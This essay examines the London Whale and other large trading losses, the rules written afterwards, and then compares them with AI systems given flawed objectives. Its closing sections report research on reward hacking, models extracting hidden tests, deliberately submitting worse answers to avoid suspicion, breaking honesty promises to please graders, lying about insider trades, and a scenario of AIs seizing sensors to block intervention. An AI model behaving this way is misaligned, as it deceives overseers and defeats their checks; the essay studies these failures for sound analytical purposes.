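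Inspectors appointed by Singapore's government were harsher, finding that details of the cash demands on all Barings' Singapore trades had gone to another Barings company every day, according to the Risk.net article *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. This finding does not show that anyone understood the data or approved the trades. The British inquiry could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone, partly because legal obstacles kept it from seeing all the documents in Singapore.

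The four cases differ in how far managers allowed the trading. Société Générale's managers tolerated small bets and missed signs of enormous ones. UBS's managers tolerated some breaches of limits, and Barings kept funding trades it did not understand. JPMorgan's managers went further and approved the strategy. The three rogue traders had to hide their positions to keep them, while the CIO's traders built theirs openly and hid losses that were small compared with the final total.

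### Which losses to count

How people classify a loss can affect who pays for it. Kerviel's lawyers argued that a French company may deduct fraud losses only if its managers neither knew about the fraud nor made it possible through obvious control failures. Société Générale had received about €1.1 billion in tax relief on its loss. On the day of the Versailles ruling, two ministers asked the tax authority to examine the consequences for the bank, as the finance ministry announced in *Michel Sapin et Christian Eckert demandent à l'Administration fiscale d'examiner le dossier* (2016).

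Classification matters just as much to someone who uses large trading losses as evidence of how agents harm the people they work for. If they collect only cases of rogue trading, every case will involve deception, and they will leave out losses like Howie Hubler's, which was larger than any of the three above.

Hubler ran a trading group at Morgan Stanley that bet against risky American mortgages. He bought default protection on about $2 billion of them and paid the premiums by selling protection on $16 billion of mortgage securities with the highest credit rating. Those securities turned out to depend on much the same kind of mortgages as the ones he had bet against, and Morgan Stanley lost roughly $9 billion by 2008. JPMorgan's CIO later combined long and short positions in a similar way.

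Morgan Stanley had created Howie Hubler's group and knew what the group was doing. The bank's risk staff tested the portfolio against a default rate of 10 per cent, and the expected profit of $1 billion became a loss of $2.7 billion. Hubler argued that defaults would never reach that level. As at JPMorgan's CIO, a trading unit dismissed an alarming test result on an authorised position.

The table below sorts ten published losses of more than $1 billion, all at banks or trading companies that employed the people responsible. The amounts are approximate and are not adjusted for inflation. "Unauthorised" means that courts or official investigators found that the trader lacked permission for the positions. Two cases are disputed. At the Austrian bank BAWAG, the chief executive backed the trades, but they were hidden from others. At the French savings bank Caisse d'Epargne, the trader denied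 exceeding his mandate.

| Class | Losses | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Morgan Stanley 2008 ($9.0 billion), JPMorgan 2012 ($6.2 billion), Deutsche Bank 2008 ($1.8 billion) | 3 | $17.0 billion |
| Unauthorised | Société Générale 2008 ($7.2 billion), Sumitomo 1996 ($2.6 billion), UBS 2011 ($2.3 billion), Barings 1995 ($1.3 billion), Daiwa 1995 ($1.1 billion) | 5 | $14.5 billion |
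| Disputed | BAWAG 2000 ($1.3 billion), Caisse d'Epargne 2008 ($1.1 billion) | 2 | $2.4 billion |

(The Deutsche Bank loss arose under Boaz Weinstein, who four years later recommended the trade against the CIO.)

Five of the ten losses were unauthorised, and they account for $14.5 billion of the $33.9 billion total, or 43 per cent. The three authorised losses add up to more than that.

The result also depends heavily on how one or two cases are classified, even when the facts stay the same. A reader who gave more weight to the faults at Société Générale might move that case to the disputed group, which would cut the unauthorised share to 22 per cent. Some definitions of rogue trading include mismarking, and under those JPMorgan would join the original five and the share would rise to 61 per cent.

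Adding three authorised hedge fund losses to the ten in the table lowers the unauthorised share to 18 per cent, mainly because of the loss at Situational Awareness. Long-Term Capital Management lost $4.6 billion in 1998 and Amaranth Advisors lost $6.5 billion in 2006, both on strategies the funds had chosen. Situational Awareness, which had borrowed heavily to bet on AI companies, lost about $35 billion in July 2026, according to Zhao's *“AI股神”崩盘记* in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. One of its early investors said everyone had known to expect violent swings.

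The trading firm Jane Street lost $15 billion in the same month, according to Fortune (2026), but it was exposed to the collapse of Situational Awareness, so adding the two losses in full could count some of the money twice.

This exercise illustrates the effect of classification. Its percentages can't be used to estimate how often traders deceive their employers, because the cases are not a random sample and nobody knows how many traders took similar risks. Hedge funds can often keep their losses private. Authorised losses at banks may be seen as just a bad quarter, while a rogue trader's loss usually leads to an investigation. Lists of losses also miss unauthorised trades that make money. If Kerviel had closed his positions at the end of 2007, he would have broken the same rules, but the bank would have made about €1.5 billion.

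## The rules written afterwards

The CIO's trades were real and managers had approved the strategy, so better trade confirmation would not have helped. The loss exposed other weaknesses: nobody had defined the hedge or properly tested the model, and the bank could lower its capital figures without selling anything. Regulators had already written guidance on testing models before 2012. They wrote rules on defining hedges afterwards, and in early December 2026 they were still finishing the American rules on calculating capital.

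The Senate subcommittee ended its March 2013 report with seven recommendations for federal regulators. Two that fit the case especially closely were that regulators should investigate large or lasting breaches of risk limits, and any new model that sharply lowers a portfolio's measured risk or capital requirement.

### Defining the hedge

Congress passed the Volcker Rule's ban on proprietary trading in 2010, but regulators had not settled the details when JPMorgan announced its loss. In August 2012 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the exemption for hedging should cover general portfolio hedges like the CIO's or only more specific risks. Five agencies issued the final rule in December 2013, which largely limited the exemption to hedges of specific risks.

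Under that rule, a bank could hedge a single position or a group of positions, but it had to identify the risk it was reducing. It needed a written policy on which instruments its traders could use, limits on the size and age of hedges, and an analysis, including correlation analysis, showing that the hedge should work. A new hedge could not create a significant new risk unless the bank hedged that risk at the same time. The bank had to keep checking the hedge and could not pay the traders in a way that rewarded prohibited trading. If one desk hedged another desk's positions, it also had to record the risk, the strategy and the responsible desk at the time of the trade.

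The Synthetic Credit Portfolio would have failed these tests as JPMorgan ran it, since the bank had no record of which assets the portfolio hedged. But if the rules had required a record, the bank would have produced one. The CIO could have named a group of company loans, bought high-yield protection against them, and described its sales of investment-grade protection as a hedge of that position. The ban on unhedged new risk would have made the January expansion harder to justify, though the traders believed, or at least argued, that the two sides offset each other.

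The duty to keep checking would probably have mattered more. Monthly tests of the portfolio against a named group of loans could have shown well before Wilmot's April analysis that the portfolio would lose money if credit worsened.

Regulators later loosened the exemption. *Agencies Issue Volcker Rule Overhaul Proposal* (ABA Banking Journal, 2018) describes their proposal, which was meant to simplify compliance. The final amendments of 2019 dropped the requirements that the analysis include correlations and that a hedge "demonstrably" reduce risk. A hedge must still be designed to reduce a specific risk. Traders no longer need the extra record if they use instruments on a list the bank approved in advance and stay within set limits.

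The rest of the framework is still in place. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) moved to renew the rule's reporting and recordkeeping requirements, according to a notice carried by Compliance Alliance (2026), a firm that advises banks.

### Checking new models

American regulators published guidance on model risk in April 2011, nine months before the CIO adopted its new VaR model. The guidance told banks to have independent staff test a model's theory and data, compare its results with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it after approval. The CIO's model fell short on nearly every point, but neither the bank's own reviewers nor the OCC enforced the guidance in 2012.

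On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the 2011 model risk guidance. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on it, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new version keeps the main principles, including testing models before use and comparing their results with outcomes. But the bulletin announcing it, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

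Guidance of this kind never had the full force of a regulation. The agencies softened it because a small bank with a few simple models does not need the same checks as JPMorgan, and they expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. They also kept their general power to act against unsafe practices, which the OCC relied on when it fined JPMorgan. But an examiner who found a large bank copying and pasting its VaR data between spreadsheets would now have to argue that the practice was unsafe, rather than just cite a departure from the guidance.

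The new definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic "such as those found within spreadsheets". The CIO's VaR calculation would still count as a model, because it used statistical methods to turn market data into an estimate of risk. The exclusion is a little awkward all the same, given that the CIO's best-known error was a division in a spreadsheet. (The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI either. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use it.)

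### Capital rules for trading desks

International regulators began rewriting the capital rules for trading books in 2012 and agreed on a standard in 2016, which they revised in 2019. The standard addresses banks' incentive to change their models. Each bank must be able to calculate its capital requirement with a standardised formula, and may use its own models only for trading desks where those models pass regular tests.

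One test compares the daily profit or loss that the risk model predicts from the day's market moves with the result from the bank's main pricing systems, over 250 trading days. The first measure is a rank correlation, which shows how closely the order of days from worst to best matches in the two sets of results. The second compares how often results of each size occur. For every level of profit or loss, the bank calculates the share of days that fell below it in each set, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. A desk loses the use of its model if the correlation is below 0.70 or the largest difference is above 0.12.

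Suppose a faulty formula halves every predicted gain and loss. The model still ranks the days in the right order, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But if results follow the normal curve, the desk's losses exceed a certain size on about 25 per cent of days, while the model predicts losses that large on only 9 per cent. That difference of 0.16 is large enough for the desk to fail.

The CIO's division error might have escaped this test, because it affected the simulated history but not necessarily the prediction for a given day. A separate back-test would then have had to catch it. Under that test, a desk also loses permission to use its model if losses exceed its 99 per cent VaR on more than 12 days in a year, when a sound model should produce two or three. If the VaR were half what it should be, losses would exceed it on about 12 per cent of days. At that rate, counting from 30 January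 2012, the desk would have reached its thirteenth such day after roughly 106 trading days, at the end of June, when most of the loss had already occurred. The back-test is more useful before approval, when a bank can run it on a year of past data, but the CIO told its reviewers that it lacked the position data to do that.

Both tests also depend on traders pricing their positions honestly. If traders choose marks that smooth out the losses, a model can look accurate because the bank is comparing it with the wrong results.

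The standardised formula would have affected the CIO more directly, because the 2016 standard requires banks to use it, rather than internal models, for tranches. The formula also fixes the correlations between positions. The bank calculates the charge with normal, higher and lower correlations, and uses the highest result. This is a crude version of the correlation stress test that might have alerted the CIO. A bank using the formula also can't lower its RWA by redesigning a model, which is how the CIO had planned to achieve $7 billion of its $13 billion reduction.

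The standard is weaker on the size of positions. Its rules for internal models set how long a bank must assume it needs to exit each type of risk, such as 40 trading days for investment-grade corporate spreads and 60 for high-yield ones. These periods do not change with the amount the bank holds. A $100 million position in IG9 and a $65 billion one are both assigned 40 days, or about two months, although JPMorgan needed roughly nine months to get out.

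In the United States, none of this was yet in force in early December 2026. Regulators first proposed their version in July 2023 but did not finish it, and they published a new one in March 2026, which OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) announced. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) explains that the new proposal makes the standardised approach the default and requires supervisors to approve internal models desk by desk. In a later briefing, the firm explains that a group of traders must have a well-defined strategy, common risk measures and joint trading limits to count as a desk. Under that definition, the CIO would have had to write down a strategy for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio and give it its own limits, and it had done neither.

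Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote on the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), gave the date as 10 December. A vote would not necessarily bring the rules into force soon, because the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted this in May in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, and reported that the lack of a deadline made it hard for risk staff to get money for the work.

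### Limit breaches and the other Senate recommendations

Regulators carried out some of the Senate's recommendations in full and others only in part.

| Senate recommendation, 2013 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finish the Volcker Rule | Done in December 2013 |
| Require written records and testing of hedges | Largely done in 2013, loosened in 2019 |
| Collect regular data on large derivatives portfolios | Partly done, through data that large trading banks report under the Volcker Rule |
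| Tighten the valuation of credit derivatives | Partly done, through reports of large disputes |
| Investigate large or lasting limit breaches | Left mostly to supervisors' judgement |
| Investigate models that sharply lower measured risk | Partly done, through notice of changes to capital models |
| Raise capital charges for derivatives trading | Partly done in 2013, with further changes awaiting a final rule |

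Before the Senate reported, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had adopted rules that require swap dealers to notify regulators of any valuation dispute above $20 million that they cannot settle within a few days. The CIO's disputes peaked at $690 million in total, so such a rule would very likely have alerted regulators to some of them. The Senate also wanted banks to measure and justify each month how far their valuations departed from midpoint prices, which would have covered the figure in Grout's spreadsheet.

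The OCC came closest to the recommendation on limits in 2014, when it adopted risk management standards for large banks. It told banks to set concentration limits, rank breaches by severity, decide in advance when to inform the board and the OCC, and record how they resolved each breach. The standards address faults at the CIO, but they put the duty on the bank. More reports of breaches would have helped in 2012 only if the OCC had followed them up.

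The recommendation on models has a similar gap. Capital rules in force since January 2013 require a bank to tell its regulator promptly about any change to an approved model that would materially alter its risk-weighted assets. The rules do not require the regulator to investigate, and they may not cover a model that the bank uses only for its own trading limits.

A simple investigation would have been enough. The OCC could have asked JPMorgan to calculate the CIO's VaR on both models for three months, as the bank later did, and the widening gap would have alerted examiners. Relative to its cost, this was probably the most useful of the seven recommendations, but regulators have only partly adopted it.

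The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General made ten recommendations to the Fed's supervisors in 2014, including that staff record why they drop a planned examination and who approved the decision, and that they immediately report serious problems in working with other agencies. It also wanted the New York Fed to consider hiring more people who understood market risk and models. The Fed's supervision division replied that it had acted on the recommendations or planned to, and senior Fed and OCC officials had been discussing their priorities together since 2013.

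### What JPMorgan changed

The bank made its own changes before most of these rules were in place. It replaced the CIO's leadership in May 2012, moved most of the remaining credit derivatives to the investment bank in July, and returned the unit to its main job of investing deposits. It introduced more than 200 new or revised limits for the CIO, including concentration limits, and added people from outside the unit to its risk committee. It also strengthened the staff who checked the traders' prices.

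JPMorgan created a bankwide models unit that reported to the chief risk officer. It also tightened its handling of limit breaches, sending significant ones to senior risk managers if they lasted three business days or exceeded the limit by more than 30 per cent. The CS01 breach would have met both conditions in January 2012. Escalating it might not have been enough, since Hogan and Dimon heard about the VaR breach that month and responded by raising the limit.

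These changes match the faults the bank's Task Force found, but their success is hard to judge because the CIO no longer runs a similar portfolio. It has had no similar loss since, but giving up the trades probably reduced the risk more than all the new limits combined.

### Cost and the risk of discouraging hedges

Banks argued from the start that strict rules would leave them with more risk. GlobalCapital's *Banks Press For Broader Volcker Exemption* reported their complaint that the proposed exemption would make hedging harder. A trader who must prove the purpose of each hedge may act too late, or leave a risk unhedged because a badly documented hedge could count as illegal trading. Capital rules can also discourage hedging if they require a bank to hold capital against a hedge without giving it enough credit for the risk the hedge removes. The derivatives industry's trade body, ISDA (2026),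 considers the latest American proposal an improvement but still finds parts of it out of line with economic risk.

A bank needs most of the required information anyway to decide how much protection to buy, and writing it down costs very little compared with a $6.2 billion loss. If the traders can't name the risk, the bank can't tell whether the trade is a hedge, and it should not get an exemption for hedges.

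That reply is convincing on documentation but less so on some of the tests. Protection against a severe recession may show little daily correlation with a bank's loans, partly because banks do not reprice most loans every day. A strict correlation test could reject such protection even if it would pay out when borrowers defaulted together. The regulators therefore had a fair reason to stop requiring correlation analysis in 2019. They had less reason to drop the requirement that a hedge demonstrably reduce risk, because a bank can show this without correlation analysis, for example by estimating what the loans and the hedge would each gain or lose in the same recession.

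## What the case says about AI systems given a flawed task

The rules written after the London Whale mostly require a bank to state a trading book's purpose and keep checking that the book serves it. Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. They train a system with a reward, a score for the behaviour they want, and their customers then give it instructions. If the reward or the instructions leave out something important, the system can do harm by following them well.

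### Flawed objectives and hidden goals

A misspecified objective is a stated goal or measure that differs from what the person who set it wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. It did not hide the problem, which anyone watching the screen could see.

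A hidden goal is one that an agent conceals and pursues against the wishes of its principal (whoever it acts for). Kerviel and the other rogue traders are the natural comparison, because they hid positions their employers had not authorised. The CIO's traders had approval for their strategy, so they are a better comparison for a misspecified objective, at least until they began hiding losses.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how flawed objectives could do harm across a whole economy. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and their work becomes too complicated for people to judge directly, so people judge it by results. In one of the small early failures, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it.

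Each time people discover a failure, they fix it by penalising it in training and adding more sensors and auditors. This works for a long time, but it trains the AI systems to prevent reports of trouble, and the systems gradually take over building and maintaining the sensors. Eventually they seize the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene, while the reports still show no problems.

Each machine in this version tries to make things look good by the standards people trained it on, and none has a secret aim. Christiano also sketches a variant in which a system has an unrelated goal and performs well in training to gain power later. He expects that variant to go wrong somewhat earlier and thinks better sensors would do much less to prevent it. He did not offer the story as a forecast, since he expected alignment to be easier and society to be less competent than in the story.

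Economists have studied flawed instructions for decades as a contract problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every circumstance. Its writer cannot foresee everything, finds some terms too costly to work out, and cannot measure some of what matters. Both conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

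They also apply a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. If an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. Weaker rewards can then be better, such as paying teachers a fixed salary instead of paying them for test scores. The CIO's revenue and RWA were easy to measure, but nobody was measuring how well the portfolio worked as a hedge. On this reasoning, JPMorgan should have made its traders' pay depend less on annual results, even if that made them less keen to earn money.

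The economist Robin Hanson drew a more reassuring lesson from this research. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to an earlier scenario of Christiano's and argues that the fear behind it does not fit what economists know about agency failures. Employers lose something when they cannot watch their agents closely, but the losses in economists' models are usually modest.

Carlier and Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that most of these models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. Economists could easily model a principal who overlooks a disastrous action, but they have had little reason to because the conclusion is so obvious. So the modest losses in these models partly reflect what economists chose to study. Dimon and Braunstein seem to have been in the position of that overlooking principal in December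 2011. When they ordered a cut in RWA, they apparently did not foresee that the traders might try to achieve it by tripling the book.

### Existing comparisons with traders

Q McCallum, in an article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly, compares AI agents with rogue traders, using Leeson as the example. McCallum imagines an agent that keeps recording nonexistent sales orders until the records are checked in a budget review or by an outside investor. McCallum suggests remedies drawn from trading floors. A company could require human approval for more than ten orders an hour, have people cross-check the agent's work, and periodically clear its memory or replace it, much as banks make traders take holidays.

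These are sensible precautions against a rogue trader like Leeson, but they would have done less at the CIO because the managers had approved the strategy and would probably have approved the orders too. A replacement for Iksil would have inherited the same conflicting instructions.

The London Whale rarely comes up in discussions of AI systems given a flawed task. Invariance Arc's *The London Whale* (2026), a short brief, argues that the bank could measure and report its breaches but had no control that turned a warning into a constraint. The brief does not discuss AI. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison between the case and AI systems, so critics have not examined the one that follows.

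### Two targets that no program could meet

The CIO's traders had orders to cut RWA, keep their default protection, avoid a fire sale and watch their profits, but nobody ranked these aims. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave AI agents a simpler task with the same fault. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal.

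The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of the cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if the program never treats anyone without sepsis. A limit of $1,000 allows at most 14 patients to be treated, so at least half of those with sepsis would die.

The researchers gave the task to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. One team member acted as project manager and split the work into eight parts, and each of the others wrote one part. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which meant roughly 17 more missed cases out of 28. The gap was about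 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The two cases are closely alike in that the people who set the task left the hardest choice to whoever did the work. The single agents and the teams had the same instructions and underlying model, yet they settled on very different compromises. A manager who leaves two goals unranked therefore cannot predict the result, even if they know the agent well.

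The experiment differs from the CIO case in the choices it offered. The agents could advance one goal only by giving up some of the other, and the programs' results showed which goal the agents had favoured. The CIO's traders found a course that seemed to satisfy every instruction at once, and the conflict stayed hidden for two months while the position grew.

The gap between teams and single agents also varied by task. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a news recommender that had to attract 5 million views while keeping misinformation to 5 per cent of the articles it chose. This was again impossible, since even ranking articles by their actual views reached only about 4.3 million views, and 72 per cent of the articles were misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

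### Working for the grader

The CIO planned to make more than half of its RWA cut by changing models, which would lower the figure without lowering the risk. An AI agent can do something similar if it gains access to whatever scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. The independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that the model had used its submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

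The case is only partly comparable to an AI system extracting hidden tests. The CIO's new VaR model went through a review, however weak, and Hagan had reasonable grounds for thinking the old one too cautious. When an AI system extracts hidden tests, nobody has approved it and there is no argument that the tests were wrong.

Such incidents also don't show why a model behaved as it did. A model trying to help the user and a model trying to please its grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping the user. Højmark and colleagues, at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI, found a way to distinguish the two. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

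The researchers made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each authority preferred and never how AI models behaved, so neither copy could simply imitate behaviour it had seen described. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. If the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is working for the grader.

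They first tried this on trivial matters, such as which of two equivalent styles to use in code. They checked the method by training models to please a known authority and confirming that it identified that authority. They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. OpenAI had saved these copies at different points in o3's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training favours whatever scored well.

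In one test the model promised a supervisor to be honest, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers prefer to compare odds because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late copy's odds by almost 70. The late copy's written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

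The late copy broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it had read any of the invented documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. It became honest when they convinced it that the grader wanted honesty, which suggests that it had been acting all along as if finishing the task was what mattered.

The CIO's traders showed a similar dependence on the measure, abandoning midpoint prices once these began to show losses. The argument over their motives has to rest on emails and recorded calls, because nobody could make two copies of Iksil and tell only one that the bank would pay him well for cutting risk at a loss. A developer can run this kind of experiment on an AI model to test its motives directly.

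How far the o3 result applies to other models is uncertain. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both results could be right, because the models were trained differently. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest one reason they might differ. Pleasing the grader works on almost any task, so training on more varied tasks should favour it over habits that suit only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could eventually replace such guesses.

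### Reports shaped by what earns credit

The CIO's traders chose marks that made their losses look smaller. AI auditors that Anthropic trained in 2026 instead overstated problems, because they were rewarded for finding them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to train a model to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its investigations looked, and separately tried rewarding it on target models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. In both cases the auditor learned to game the reward by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established.

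A bank that rewards small losses and a developer that rewards alarming findings will each see more of them reported, whatever the facts. The two cases are less alike in what Grout and the auditors knew. Grout had a spreadsheet showing the loss at midpoints and sent New York a smaller figure. The auditors' behaviour doesn't show that they withheld a more accurate answer. They may have learned to write the kind of report that scored well.

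### Many checkers and no one responsible

JPMorgan's Model Review Group approved the VaR model on a condition that nobody followed up on. The New York Fed left oversight of the CIO to the OCC, which overlooked missing reports. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead.

Srinivasan and colleagues found the same pattern in the sepsis experiment. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents did. Some agents noticed the harm but treated dealing with it as somebody else's job.

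The researchers then estimated how much of the safety gap these three behaviours could explain. Across the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The behaviours therefore account for about 84 per cent of the gap. (This is a statistical association, so something else about the more careful runs may have contributed. On the news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.)

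Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Group chats helped in some cases. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Also giving the team a written statement of the safety requirements brought the gain to about 32 points.

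This seems the closest of the four comparisons. The agents mostly kept to their assigned parts, which is normally what a user wants, and the harm came from their combined work. Similarly, JPMorgan's Valuation Control Group passed marks that looked acceptable individually but together understated losses by about $500 million.

But the CIO's chief risk officer, Goldman, also had the job of looking at the whole, and he did not respond vigorously to the breaches. The safety lead in the experiment could rewrite the program, so a closer equivalent would be a risk officer who could close positions without the traders' consent. A person in that role would also have to stand up to colleagues and superiors, a difficulty the experiment did not include.

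### When the developer changes the test

The comparison applies to organisations as well as their agents. When the CIO exceeded its VaR limit, its managers could sell positions or change the model. A developer whose AI system does badly on a safety test can try to change how the system behaves in general, or change the test result.

Developers may do the latter without meaning to. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeking model out of misbehaviour may teach it only what graders reward in situations like the test. Its score would then improve even if its behaviour in other situations did not. They cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders, but they call this evidence preliminary.

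Sometimes a test does need changing. Rosu and Wang dropped both of their original rewards because the auditors were gaming them. Instead, they had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they added target models with nothing wrong with them so that the auditor could not score well by always reporting a problem. They then tried the new auditor on harder targets that it had not seen in training, and its skills carried over. The CIO, in contrast, switched VaR models while in breach of its limit and after very little back-testing.

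Even a justified change can loosen a limit. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it misbehaves in at most 2 per cent of test situations, and a new model misbehaves in 4 per cent. Staff find that half of these failures come from badly written situations and remove those situations, so the model passes at 2 per cent. Even if they are right about the faults, an older model that scored 2 per cent on the original test might score 1 per cent on the corrected one. The threshold would then have to fall to 1 per cent to permit the same amount of misbehaviour as before.

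The developer can easily find out by running the older model through both versions. JPMorgan's staff raised the equivalent question when the bank introduced its new VaR model, but it left the limit at $95 million. The example shows how a developer could repeat that mistake, not that any developer has.

### Where the comparison fails

The CIO's traders had careers and pay to protect, which is an ordinary explanation for much of what they did, but it doesn't apply to an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a human agent has its own interests, while an AI system's goals come from its designers and so should in principle match theirs. A conflict arises when the reward departs from what the designers wanted. The remedies therefore differ. JPMorgan could change its traders' incentives or replace the traders, while a developer can retrain the system, though this may introduce a new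 fault while fixing an old one.

The traders also understood what the bank wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show why this matters with the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward does not take vases into account. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, because people read unwritten terms into a contract and expect to be blamed or charged for the damage if they ignore them.

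The contrast between the traders and AI systems now looks weaker on both sides. Iksil noticed the danger, called the positions "scary" and warned his superiors, but the traders went on to triple the book. The late copies of o3 had also learned from the documents that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and their reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict before they broke the promise. Knowing what the principal wanted did not stop the traders or the model from acting against it.

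A bigger difference is that a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. JPMorgan's best check on the marks came from outside firms that had their own prices and their own money at stake. An AI reviewer running on the same model as the agent it reviews is much less independent. But copies also make experiments possible, whereas the events of the first quarter of 2012 can't be rerun. Srinivasan and colleagues could repeat the sepsis task 30 times under each arrangement.

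AI systems also work much faster. Lloyd Blankfein, the former chief executive of Goldman Sachs, recalled that everyone on his first trading floor could hear a mistake, whereas software can now make 70,000 transactions. Reporting his remarks in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software fault. At their pace in early 2012, the CIO's traders would have needed about four years to make 70,000 trades. Drew's order to stop came two months late but still before most of the loss. If a manager were equally slow to stop a fast AI system, the full loss might already have happened.

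JPMorgan's failure of oversight is a poor guide to how well people would oversee AI systems that understand more than they do. The Synthetic Credit Portfolio was complicated, but a competent risk manager with the trade records could have seen that it was growing, so JPMorgan's overseers failed at a comparatively easy task. In Christiano's story, by contrast, people cannot evaluate the machines' work. Carlier and Davidson searched for economic models in which the agent reasons better than the principal and found only two papers.

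### How a flawed task can lead to concealment

The traders' mismarking makes it hard to separate flawed objectives from hidden goals. An approved task that was going badly and a reason to fear reporting it were enough to lead them to hide losses, even without a secret plan at the start.

A 2023 simulation followed the same course. Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trader for a struggling company and gave it an illegal tip about a merger. Fortune (2023) reported that the model reasoned that the company's survival outweighed the risk of insider trading, and made the trade. It told its manager that it had relied on market information, and lied when asked directly. The columnist Matt Levine, in *The Robots Will Insider Trade* (2023), called this a very human form of misalignment and noted that some human hedge-fund traders had given in to the same pressure. One staged scenario with an old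 model shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often.

Højmark and colleagues describe a more recent case that Anthropic documented. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Like the trader who shades a mark, the model was managing what a checker would see, and in both cases the deception served the task they already had.

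An agent with a hidden goal deceives in order to pursue something its principal never asked for. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls this "scheming" and gives self-preservation as an example of such a goal. Højmark and colleagues draw a related distinction between a model that treats the grader's approval as an end in itself and one that seeks approval to avoid being modified and so protect some other aim. The two look the same while a grader is present, and their test does not separate them. They could behave differently once nobody is checking, since a model that sought approval only as protection would have no further reason to behave well.

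A developer who searches only for deception may therefore find the problem late, or miss it. In the researchers' tests, copies of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it in its reasoning. At JPMorgan, uncovering all the hidden losses in March would still have left an enormous position that the CIO's managers had authorised.

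### What one case adds to an estimate of AI risk

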